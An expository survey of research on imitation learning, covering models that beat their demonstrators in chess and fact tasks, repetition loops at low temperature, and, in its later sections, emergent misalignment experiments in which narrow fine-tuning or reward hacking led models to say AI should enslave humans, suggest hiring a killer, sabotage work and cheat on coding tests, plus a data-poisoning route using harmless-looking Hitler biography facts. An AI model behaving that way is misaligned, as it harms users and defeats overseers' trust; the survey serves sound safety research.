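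The experiment also differs from the theory in a way that makes the result a little surprising. In the propositions, the vote is over whole answers, but ChessFormer picks one character at a time. Suppose that three knight moves have a probability of 15 percent each and one queen move has 35 percent. The queen move is the most likely, but the letter N, which begins every knight move, has a probability of 45 percent. The model writes N and then plays a move that had a probability of only 15 percent. Low temperature still raised the rating, so such cases cannot have cancelled the benefit.

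### Why the third model stayed level

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of ChessFormer 1500 to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same does not hold between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players.

They tested this by measuring how much players disagree in the same position. Their measure was entropy, which is zero if everyone plays the same move and highest if players spread evenly over all legal moves. They divided it by its maximum to get a figure between 0 and 1. In a position with 32 legal moves, for example, the maximum is 5 bits, so if players divide evenly among four moves, the entropy is 2 bits and the figure is 0.4. The average figure was highest for the games capped at 1000, lower for those capped at 1300 and lowest for those at 1500, as the explanation requires.

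This evidence is supportive but not strong. The measurement needs positions with more than 100 recorded moves, and a million games supplied only about 3,000 of these for each cap. They come from openings, the start of the middlegame and endings, so the measurement leaves out most of the middlegame, where nearly every position is unique. Entropy also doesn't measure whether disagreement is helpful. If half the players choose one losing move and half choose another, entropy is high, but any vote still picks a losing move.

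A simpler possible explanation is that all three models ended up near 1500 because a network of this size can't play much better after this much training on game text. Training the same network on games by 2000-rated players would test this, because a rating well above 1500 would rule it out.

Diversity was easier to control in an artificial task. Zhang and colleagues gave five simulated demonstrators slightly different, faulty versions of a correct rule for sorting points into ten classes, and trained a simple model on 10,000 of their answers. The model beat the best demonstrator when the faults were large and varied and the temperature was low. The researchers also found that lower temperatures improved the scores of several language models on SQuAD 2.0, a test of questions about Wikipedia passages. This doesn't show that the language models outperformed the people whose text they had learned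 from, because nobody scored those people.

### Human teachers and an engine as teacher

The idea for ChessFormer came from Maia, a program that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg designed to play like ordinary people. They trained nine networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million Lichess games each. Maia plays the move its network rates as most probable for a human, without searching ahead. It correctly predicted 46 to 53 percent of human moves in those bands, while Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, reached at most 46 percent and Stockfish at most 41. Letting Maia search ahead lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

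Always playing the most probable move amounts to a temperature of zero. According to a blog post by Zhang and colleagues, the Maia network trained on players rated 1100 to 1200 consistently performs at around 1500. So a program can predict the individual moves of weak players better than any engine and still play better than all of those players. Another Maia result is consistent with this. Of the five networks for which McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg list the best match, four most accurately predicted players one or two bands above their own training data. The fifth was trained on the top band, so there was no higher band to match. Voting would produce this pattern, although good moves are also easier to predict in general. A later version, *Maia-2* (2024), uses a single network for all skill levels, trained on 169 million games.

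The demonstrator in ChessBench, a data set that Google DeepMind researchers released in 2024, is the chess engine Stockfish. It scored the legal moves in positions from 10 million games, and transformers learned to predict the scores. The largest transformer, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess without searching ahead. That is far stronger than ChessFormer and stronger than almost any human. But the model remained weaker than Stockfish, so it did not transcend its demonstrator by the definition used for ChessFormer. Engines make few random errors, so there are few for a vote to remove.

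### Voting, selecting and combining on invented facts

Abreu and colleagues built a setting where, unlike in chess, they controlled what each demonstrator knew. They took a network of facts from Wikidata, an online database, and replaced the names with fictional ones, so that the answers could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. Simulated demonstrators, each with a partly wrong copy of the facts, then wrote short paragraphs of sentences such as "The {relation} of {head} is {tail}". The researchers fine-tuned a model on these paragraphs, had it complete similar sentences, and checked its answers against the true facts.

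The first experiment tested voting, which the paper calls skill denoising. Each demonstrator knew a random 20 percent of the facts and had a random wrong answer for each of the others. With 100 such demonstrators, a GPT-2 model that always gave its most probable answer was right more than 80 percent of the time. At temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to 20 percent, as expected of a model that faithfully copies an even mixture of the demonstrators. Choosing the most probable answer works because about 20 of the 100 demonstrators agree on the true answer to a question, while the other 80 are spread over many false ones, so the true answer is usually the most common. With only five demonstrators, typically one would give the correct answer and the other four would each give a different wrong one, so no answer would win the vote.

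Skill selection, the second route, depends on people writing mostly about what they know. Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 topics and varied how closely the demonstrators kept to the topics they knew. At the strictest setting, a demonstrator who is right about 90 percent of a topic writes down 90 percent of its facts, and one who is right about 1 percent writes down 1 percent. At the loosest setting tested, the figures are 92 and 21 percent, so the data contain much more writing by people who know little about the topic. The model's accuracy rose steadily as demonstrators kept more closely to what they knew. With enough demonstrators, it was nearly perfect even when each knew only 1 percent of all the facts. Voting may account for part of this result, unless the demonstrators shared their wrong answers.

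The third experiment tested the model on questions that no demonstrator could answer. These were two-hop questions, which require chaining two facts, and the two facts always belonged to different demonstrators. Here the demonstrators made no errors. The model was Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, and its training data included up to 80,000 two-hop examples, each built from facts that a single demonstrator knew.

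| Condition | Accuracy on two-hop questions that no demonstrator could answer |
|---|---|
| Guessing from which names and relations occur together | 20% |
| All 80,000 two-hop examples | 34% |
| The same, with single facts phrased in varied ways | 37% |
| Writing out the intermediate fact first | Over 60% |

Abreu and colleagues call this skill generalization, and the model showed it only weakly. It knew nearly all the single facts but failed to combine two of them about two-thirds of the time. Accuracy rose with the number of two-hop examples, which fits the explanation that training finds the general rule once a lookup table becomes too large. Varying the wording of the two-hop examples made no difference. Letting the model write the intermediate name improved accuracy the most. Abreu and colleagues note that this turns the problem back into skill selection, because each step is then a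 question that some demonstrator could answer.

Voting works best when mistakes are random and independent, as they were in the first experiment, and it cannot remove a misconception that the demonstrators share. None of the three routes adds knowledge that the group as a whole lacked, and Abreu and colleagues say that their framework does not capture skill discovery. Zhang and colleagues also caution that ChessFormer's results are not evidence of new reasoning.

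### When the most probable text is the worst

Lowering the temperature can also make output much worse and much less like the training data. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 passages from web pages for up to 200 tokens. They counted a continuation as stuck if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. Low perplexity means the text is predictable.

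| Text | Stuck in repetition | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.28% | 12.4 |
| Sampled at temperature 1 | 0.22% | 22.7 |
| Sampled at temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.3 |
| Sampled at temperature 0.7 from the 40 likeliest tokens | 8.86% | 3.5 |
| Beam search, which keeps the 16 most probable drafts as it goes | 28.94% | 1.5 |
| Most probable token every time | 73.66% | 1.5 |

A biased coin shows how the most probable output can be unlike typical outputs. Suppose it lands heads 60 percent of the time. The most likely sequence of ten tosses is all heads, with a probability of 0.6 percent. Each sequence of six heads and four tails has a probability of only 0.12 percent, but there are 210 of them, so together they occur 25 percent of the time. A program that has learned the coin's behaviour perfectly but always outputs the more likely side will produce only heads.

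Human writing is more like the tosses than the row of heads. Holtzman and colleagues found that it rarely stays predictable for several consecutive words. They conjecture that this is intrinsic to language, because people avoid stating the obvious.

The coin example is incomplete because coin tosses are independent, whereas a language model computes each probability from the text so far, including its own output. Holtzman and colleagues found that, for the vast majority of phrases they tried, even randomly chosen ones, the probability of a phrase rose with every repetition, so a loop gets harder to leave the longer it lasts. Their figures for temperature 1 also show that GPT-2 did not match human text perfectly. If it had, its samples would have been as predictable to it as human text, with a perplexity near 12. Their perplexity was nearly 23 because the model drew unlikely tokens, which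 led it into contexts it handled badly.

Picking the most probable answer helped in the chess and fact experiments, where each question had a best answer, unlike an open-ended story, which has no single best next word. But newer work on reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer, shows that low temperature can cause problems even when a question has a right answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested open reasoning models on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, and counted an answer as looping if the same long run of text appeared at least 20 times. Every reasoning model it tested looped at low temperature. At temperature 0, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 30 percent of its answers, while the 32-billion-parameter model it was trained to imitate looped in only 4 percent.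 The smaller model looped on 51 percent of the hardest problems and 13 percent of the easiest.

A perfect copy of the larger model would have looped as rarely as the original. The difference must come from errors in what the smaller model learned, and Pipis and colleagues show two ways such errors can produce loops. Suppose that at some step in a proof, the demonstrator takes the correct next step 70 percent of the time and goes back to restate something 30 percent of the time. A student that cannot tell the correct step from four others minimizes its loss by splitting that 70 percent evenly, giving each of the five 14 percent. Going back still has 30 percent, so it is now the most probable choice. At low temperature the student goes back every time, although the demonstrator usually went forward.

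They reproduced this with small transformers that had to find the correct path out of five through a diagram. Always taking the most probable step led to the goal 5 percent of the time, while picking one of the paths at random would succeed 20 percent of the time.

Another version of the task had no hard step. The demonstrator tried the five paths at random until one led to the goal. The trained model's probabilities were almost even, but the small errors in them persisted, and the model's top choice was the same on 80 percent of consecutive visits to the junction. At temperature 0 it kept returning to the same paths and succeeded 44 percent of the time, compared with about 99 percent at higher temperatures. Changing the demonstrations slightly, so that they favoured untried paths, raised success at temperature 0 to 100 percent. (Pipis and colleagues retrained these small models after finding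 a software error, and their main conclusions held.)

Pipis and colleagues call a higher temperature a stopgap because it breaks the loops but leaves the wrong probabilities in place. In a version of the hard task that allowed some exploration, the model took 67 steps on average at temperature 1, while a perfect learner would have needed 25.

Researchers still disagree about how much training data contributes to repetition in models' output. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found a strong correlation between repetition in training text and repetition in output. Stopping a model from attending to repeated words during training greatly reduced its repetition. Other researchers attribute repetition to the trained network, for example to circuits that copy earlier text. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) points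 out that causal experiments on this question have to train their own models, so they cover few models and a single training recipe.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) identifies internal features of Qwen3-8B that are active during repetition. Amplifying them increased repetition, and suppressing them reduced it. The same features were active when the model repeated a user's question on request, so removing them in training might also damage that ability. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) traces loops in reasoning models to moments when the reasoning reaches an impasse. The model's attention to its own recent text then keeps the loop going.

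These findings are compatible. In one experiment, Pipis and colleagues made one in a thousand training examples an endless loop. This barely affected how the model began its answers, but once a loop had started, the probability of continuing it rose towards 1. In the data, text that has already repeated itself many times usually keeps repeating, so staying in a loop can be accurate imitation even when entering it was a mistake.

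### Robots

Robotics would be a natural place to repeat the chess result, because a person who repeatedly guides a robot arm through a task makes small, varied mistakes. Several studies from 2026 examine related questions, but they do not establish that a robot's learned policy can beat its best demonstrator by imitation alone.

Imitation loss is a poor guide to success on the task, so researchers have to measure on the task itself whether a robot has outperformed its demonstrators. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained simulated robot arms on scripted demonstrations designed to resemble human ones. Success generally held up or kept rising long after the loss on unseen demonstrations began to worsen. On one task, 50,000 demonstrations gave slightly lower success than 10,000 from the same source, and the gap remained with a network four times as large. They tentatively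 suggest that a policy that closely follows its nearest memorised demonstration is less likely to drift into unfamiliar situations. *Tune to Learn* (2026) also found that a lower imitation loss did not mean better performance.

*Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026) found large gains from letting a policy make up to five attempts and counting the best. The policy could often produce a successful sequence of actions, but not reliably in a single attempt. In chess, a low temperature favors the better moves because they are already the most common, but picking the best of five attempts requires a way to judge them, which imitation does not provide.

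In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (Song, Mittal and Jain, 2026), human operators controlling a robot succeeded in at most one attempt in ten at pouring wine, carrying a plate of tomatoes or standing a marker upright. Song and colleagues then had a coding agent write guardrails that block or adjust risky commands, such as tilting the plate too far. With these guardrails, the operators succeeded 70 to 90 percent of the time. Policies trained on the guarded demonstrations, including some failed ones, succeeded 60 to 70 percent of the time. The policies far outperformed the unaided operators but did not outperform the guarded demonstrations, and the same guardrails were still filtering the policies' commands.

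## Experiments in which narrow harmful training spreads

Researchers scored the chess, fact and robot models on the kind of task they were trained on. To study emergent misalignment, researchers fine-tune a model on a narrow set of bad examples, then ask it about subjects those examples didn't cover. They count a reply as misaligned if it is harmful or hostile to people and the user didn't ask for anything like that.

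### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known experiment. The researchers assembled 6,000 requests for programming help and paired each with a reply consisting only of code with a security hole. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets anyone on the computer alter the copy. No reply mentions its flaw, and the researchers removed references to security from the requests. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, a finished assistant from OpenAI, to imitate the replies.

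The model learned the narrow task, writing insecure code for more than 80 percent of new programming requests, which the original GPT-4o rarely did. The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They sampled many answers at temperature 1 and had another copy of GPT-4o score each one from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

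The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and one suggested hiring a killer to a user who was tired of her husband. The same training made GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, give misaligned answers about 50 percent of the time, but it had almost no effect on weaker models.

Even so, GPT-4o answered normally four times out of five. If misaligned answers were a minority on every question, a low temperature should mostly remove them, as it removes water from the toy model's answers. A referee asked about this, according to the *Peer Review File* published with the *Nature* article. Betley and colleagues repeated the test at lower temperatures and found misaligned answers at every temperature they tried, with no clear trend, so these answers are not just rare samples.

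### What the controls rule out

One comparison model, fine-tuned to write secure code for similar requests, did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause the effect.

Another model was trained to comply with harmful requests, which is called jailbreak fine-tuning. It did comply, but it did not show the same hostility in reply to innocent questions. The insecure-code model usually still refused openly harmful requests, yet it gave harmful answers to people who had not asked for anything harmful. One referee considered the main result unsurprising, since earlier work had traced refusals to a single direction in a model's activations, and narrow training might therefore weaken refusals on every subject at once. The comparison matters because weaker refusals would not explain why a model tells a bored user to take expired medicine.

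In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) trained two open models to stop refusing requests in one domain, either cybersecurity or safety, and found that the models could also refuse less often in unrelated domains. They call this emergent misalignment too, although it resembles the jailbreak control more than the insecure-code result.

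The most informative control keeps the insecure code but changes the request, so that the user asks for code with security holes, for example to teach a class. A model trained on these pairs did not become misaligned on the eight questions, so the code itself cannot cause the misalignment. Sinister vocabulary cannot explain it either, since "exploit" never occurs in the data and "payload" occurs five times in 6,000 examples. Betley and colleagues conclude that the misalignment depends on the intent the reply suggests. Handing over flawed code without a warning suggests malice or indifference, unless the user asked for it.

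A referee suggested, more modestly, that the teaching request is simply a strong cue that the model associates with the behaviour. Later evidence gives this some support. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the requested-code examples, then added cues from the training prompts to the test questions, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. The model now gave a significant number of misaligned answers. This would be odd if the request had made the code wholly innocent, so the request seems to confine the effect to certain contexts rather than prevent it.

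### Evil numbers and the pull of format

Betley and colleagues also produced the effect with data that contain no code or advice. They instructed GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then deleted the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the 14,927 resulting sequences, in which numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, appear often. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to the eight questions, most often when the questions' wording imposed the same kind of format as the training prompts did. Fine-tuning on numbers generated with no instruction, or with an instruction to be helpful, led to zero or near-zero misalignment.

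The demonstrator in this experiment was playing a villain, so a model that became villainous after training on the numbers had, in a sense, learned something true about the demonstrator.

Format also affected the insecure-code models. When they had to answer in Python strings, which look like the training replies, all of them gave misaligned answers more often, including those that had shown no misalignment on the plain questions. The harm is thus greatest on prompts that resemble the training data in subject or format, and it decreases as prompts become less similar.

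Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured that distance before any fine-tuning. They took 822 prompts that people had sent to chatbots and compared each prompt's activations, the numbers a network computes internally, with the average for the fine-tuning prompts. Prompts closer to that average drew more harmful replies after fine-tuning. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. This figure overstates how well distance predicts the reply to a single prompt, because it comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and from the network layer that gave the best result. When they rewrote the same content in a different format, for example turning medical advice into code, misalignment fell by 52.5 percent on average.

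### When the spread appears, and in which models

Betley and colleagues tested whether a developer could avoid the harmful side effect by stopping training early. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on either secure or insecure code, with five runs of each, and tested the models every ten steps. The two groups' coding diverged within the first 40 steps. The probabilities the models gave to misaligned answers began to diverge at around step 40 and kept rising in the insecure group. Skill at the narrow task was still improving then, so the researchers do not expect early stopping to be a simple remedy.

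The researchers also tested a base model. After fine-tuning on code, it answered every question with more code, so they placed each question inside an unfinished web application and let the model fill in the reply that a visitor would see. The base model trained on insecure code gave misaligned replies at a high rate, unlike the one trained on secure code. Its rate was even higher than the assistant version's in the same test.

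The base model had been trained only by imitation, so the spread does not require any other training objective.

A referee objected that filling in a web application is too similar to the training task to count as spreading. Betley and colleagues replied that many of the answers have nothing to do with security holes, such as one that told a bored visitor to hurt themselves. They had also raised the coherence threshold from 50 to 95 and checked by hand that the remaining answers usually contained more than bad code. They concede that the line is blurry, since a script that pops up the words "join my cult" is both insecure code and a misaligned answer. The exact rates for base models are therefore uncertain, but the contrast with secure code is large.

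### Bad advice about medicine, money and sport

Insecure code is poorly suited to studying the effect in open models. After training on it, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct gave misaligned answers only 6 percent of the time and incoherent ones 33 percent of the time. The same training did not misalign the ordinary chat version of the model.

Other researchers got a cleaner effect by training on plain text instead of code. They had GPT-4o write harmful answers to innocent questions about medicine, personal finance and extreme sports. In one answer, it tells a kayaker heading for white water that a helmet and life jacket are not strictly necessary. An ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on one of these sets gave misaligned answers to the eight questions 18 to 39 percent of the time. More than 99 percent of its answers were coherent, compared with 67 percent for the coding model trained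 on insecure code. After training on the sports advice, 90 percent of the misaligned answers were about something other than sport.

Betley and colleagues note in their review of this work that the effect appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, though it was weaker in Gemma. Most of these runs used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small matrices added to a frozen model. Training all the parameters had the same result, so the effect does not depend on LoRA.

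### Mixing bad examples with good ones

A company's fine-tuning data would seldom consist entirely of bad examples, and early follow-up work suggested that diluting the bad examples protected well against misalignment. In the *Peer Review File*, Betley and colleagues cite a finding that misalignment appeared only if at least 75 percent of the examples were insecure code, or at least 25 percent were bad medical advice.

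Dubiński and colleagues found that such figures depend on how the questions are asked. They trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them the eight questions both plainly and with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string.

| Insecure code in the mix | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, Python string | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, Python string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
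| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment remained even when insecure code made up only 5 percent of the training mix. Models trained first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations showed the same pattern. They passed the standard test but failed the one with a coding cue.

In another experiment, the good and bad training examples were all recipes, and only the fish dishes contained poison. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, but gave none to a user bored on a road trip.

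Part of this is what one would expect from imitation. The mixed data contain good answers in one context and bad ones in another, and a model that matches its data in each context should reproduce that difference. But the data don't determine how far each context extends, such as what a model trained on poisoned fish recipes should say about a fishing trip, or whether a model trained on code with security holes should be hostile towards people.

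### Cheating on coding tasks

In the experiments so far, someone chose the bad examples and the model imitated them. Bad behaviour can also arise during reinforcement learning. A model rewarded when its program passes a set of tests may find a way to make them pass without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learns such cheating can also misbehave in other situations. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) summarises the procedure. The Anthropic team first told a model about possible cheats, either in its prompt or through further training on invented documents that described them. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from the company's real training process, in which the cheats worked. The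 model learned to cheat and then also misbehaved in tests unrelated to those tasks, including by sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious users. The model was learning from its own rewarded outputs, so broad misbehaviour can arise without imitation of bad answers.

It is unclear how reliably this happens. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the procedure with open models. Their models learned to cheat consistently, but the wider misalignment varied widely between models and tests. In some models, training on the documents raised misalignment before reinforcement learning began, which the Anthropic team had not seen.

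In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov left out both the documents and the hints. The two open models they trained, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, discovered cheats on their own and cheated on some new tasks, but showed essentially no broader misalignment. Both models did become broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on bad examples.

One explanation Yudelson and Ivanov consider is that the documents teach a model to treat cheating as a single trait, perhaps that of a malicious character. The model would then learn the association through imitation, and reward would lead it to act on that association. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Golechha and colleagues saw some spread when they described the cheats only in the prompt. Yudelson and Ivanov also acknowledge that their reinforcement learning may have been too weak,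 or their cheats too varied to form one trait.

### Inoculation prompting

If the spread depends on what a training example implies about the speaker, changing that implication should change the spread, even if the answers stay the same. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) tested this by starting each training example with a sentence that asks for the unwanted trait, then testing the trained model without that sentence.

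The simplest case used arithmetic questions with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. GPT-4.1 trained on these examples also used Spanish and capitals when answering questions on other subjects. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training put less pressure on the model to use Spanish in general.

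Tan and colleagues propose that a training prompt that asks for a trait makes the trait less surprising, and so reduces the pressure for a change that affects every context. When a model is trained to imitate a token to which it gives probability p, the pressure to raise that token's score (the raw number that the model converts into a probability) is proportional to 1 − p. Suppose that the first word of a harmful answer has a probability of 0.01 after a neutral prompt and 0.9 after a prompt that asks for harm. The value of 1 − p then falls from 0.99 to 0.1, so training changes the model less.

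Adding the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code or on examples of reward hacking. The models still wrote insecure code when tested without the sentence, so they had learned the narrow task. A more specific sentence, saying that the model's code often has a subtle error, also worked. A similar sentence that didn't mention errors had no such effect, and neither did a meaningless string, which suggests that the the sentence's content matters.

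In another test, Tan and colleagues first taught a small Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. The method can draw on what a model has learned about a speaker, but not reliably.

Tan and colleagues see the control in which users ask for insecure code as a form of inoculation. But they found that an inoculated model could still become broadly misaligned when prompted with "You write secure code", which is hard to explain by the prompt's meaning. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed that prompts similar in form to the inoculation sentence can trigger misalignment, even if they mean the opposite. The effect was weaker when the model had written the training answers itself or when those answers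 included reasoning. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation also worked with reinforcement learning, which Tan and colleagues had not tested.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) helps explain which prompts bring a suppressed behaviour back. In Qwen2.5 models, the prompts that did this most strongly produced activations similar to those from the inoculated training prompts. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours.

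### How much of the effect is measurement

Most of these rates come from a few questions and a language model acting as judge. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, point out that many studies use about 50 questions and some use fewer than ten. They also rescored one set of answers with different judges and slightly different threshold rules, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent.

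Judges do not agree closely with people either. When Li, Dai and colleagues scored 200 answers by hand, their scores had a correlation of about 0.6 with the judge's.

Choosing other questions can also shrink the effect. Betley and colleagues wrote 48 more questions before seeing any results on them. A referee noted that misalignment on these questions was around 3 percent or less in every model except GPT-4o. The researchers replied by reporting much higher rates for GPT-4.1 and arguing that the exact size matters less than the fact that a model gives such answers at all. This is a fair reply if the aim is to show that the effect exists, since a lenient judge cannot explain a difference between 20 percent and zero when the same judge scored both models. But comparing models, data sets or remedies across studies requires knowing the size, and a threefold difference between two papers may come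 from the scoring alone.

Fine-tuning can also damage a model by erasing knowledge or some of its earlier safety training. Betley and colleagues excluded incoherent answers, but a damaged model can also give bad answers that are coherent. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but odd material, 5.88 percent of its coherent answers were misaligned after training on unpopular tastes in art and music, and 4.52 percent after training on toilet humour. A rate of 5 percent after training on harmful examples is therefore weak evidence that their harmfulness caused the misalignment.

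### A benchmark with matched controls

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tried to address these problems together in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and dangerous content. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 data sets and left out test items on the same subject as the training data. Two judges from different model families scored the answers.

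Twelve of the data sets also had a control model, trained on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no rise in misaligned behaviour, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning itself can account for the rises in the other models. But good answers are close to what the models would have written anyway, so the controls cannot separate the effect of harmful answers from the effect of unfamiliar ones.

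The benchmark expresses each change as a share of the room left for getting worse:

Shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 20 percent of its answers before fine-tuning and 60 percent afterwards, the shift is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The table gives averages over all the data sets, with changes in capability and coherence in percentage points.

| Model | Average shift | Capability | Coherent answers |
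|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Lost capability may explain part of the result for Ministral, but it does not explain the effect in general, since three models with shifts of about 0.2 became slightly more capable. Coherence is a greater worry because the benchmark scores behaviour only on coherent answers, so it leaves out many more of Qwen3-8B's answers after fine-tuning than before.

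Model size did not predict susceptibility, whereas earlier studies had mostly found more misalignment in larger models. The two newest models changed least. For Qwen3.8-27B, this may be due to the fine-tuning method, because LoRA did not change much of the mechanism that model uses to combine information across a text. Each combination of model and data had only one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

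Domingues and colleagues put the original eight questions to the same models. The resulting rates correlated well with the average shift (rank correlation 0.84), but did not reliably show which behaviours had changed. For example, deception rose in every model, but the questions often failed to detect it. They also detected almost none of the effect of training on insecure code, even though that training had become well known through its results on these questions. After it, the eight open models had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the questions, while the larger test found a shift of 0.18 in discrimination.

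## Experiments in which harmless data changes unrelated behaviour

Most of the data sets that caused emergent misalignment contained something a careful reader would object to, such as a security hole or dangerous medical advice. Later experiments produced equally broad changes in behaviour with harmless examples.

Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for a species of bird and the assistant gives a name that people used in the 19th century but not today. The model then answered questions on other subjects as if it were the 19th century. It answered that the United States had 38 states and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. These answers belong to different decades, since the telegraph spread in the 1840s and the country had 38 states only from 1876 to 1889.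 This fits the researchers' caution that the new persona may be a loose set of behaviours that share only the assumption that it is the 19th century, rather than one coherent character.

Other narrow data sets had similar effects. A model trained on the German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. Another model, trained to name only Israeli dishes when asked for a dish, gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Its internal features for Israel in general became more active, but its features for Israeli food did not.

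One experiment fine-tuned a model on 90 questions and answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner's music. Each answer is harmless and true of many other people, but almost nobody else matches all 90. If each fact were true of one person in ten, independently of the rest, nine facts would narrow eight billion people to about eight. The fine-tuned model adopted Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. An attacker could therefore corrupt a model with data that a filter for suspicious examples might let through.

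### Why the whole century and not just the birds

Betley and colleagues explain the bird result with Bayes' rule. The plausibility of a hypothesis after seeing some data is proportional to its plausibility beforehand, called the prior, times the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, called the likelihood:

P(speaker | data) ∝ P(speaker) × P(data | speaker)

Suppose a modern assistant would give an outdated bird name one time in a hundred and a 19th-century speaker half the time. Each example multiplies the odds of the 19th-century speaker by 50, so four examples outweigh prior odds of a million to one against it. All 208 multiply the odds by about 10³⁵³. Even if the exact figures are different, the modern assistant is no longer a plausible explanation for the data.

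A third candidate is a speaker who is 19th-century only about birds and modern about everything else. This speaker answers every training question exactly as the full 19th-century speaker would, so the two have the same likelihood. Their relative plausibility therefore depends only on the prior, however many bird questions are added. For the broad change to occur, the birds-only speaker must have had the lower prior.

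Betley and colleagues offer some reasons why training GPT-4.1 on 19th-century bird names might make it sound Victorian on other subjects too. Its pretraining data must include many texts with 19th-century speakers and presumably none with a speaker who turns Victorian only when naming birds, so the model should already represent the ordinary 19th-century speaker far better. Their fine-tuning was also brief and used LoRA, which probably kept the model close to what it could already represent. Other researchers had earlier found, using bad medical advice, that a narrowly misaligned model needed larger parameter changes than a broadly misaligned one to fit the training data equally well, but nobody had repeated that measurement for the bird names.

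The researchers warn that explaining the result after the fact is different from predicting what a new data set will do. The explanation is weakest on the prior, which nobody measured before the fine-tuning. If the model had used old bird names but otherwise answered normally, a higher prior for the birds-only speaker would have explained that equally well. The outcome also varies with the model and the surrounding data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that two small open models trained on the bird names alone gave 19th-century answers at most 10 percent of the time, and that the rate depended on what other data was mixed in.

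### Political views from dry economics answers

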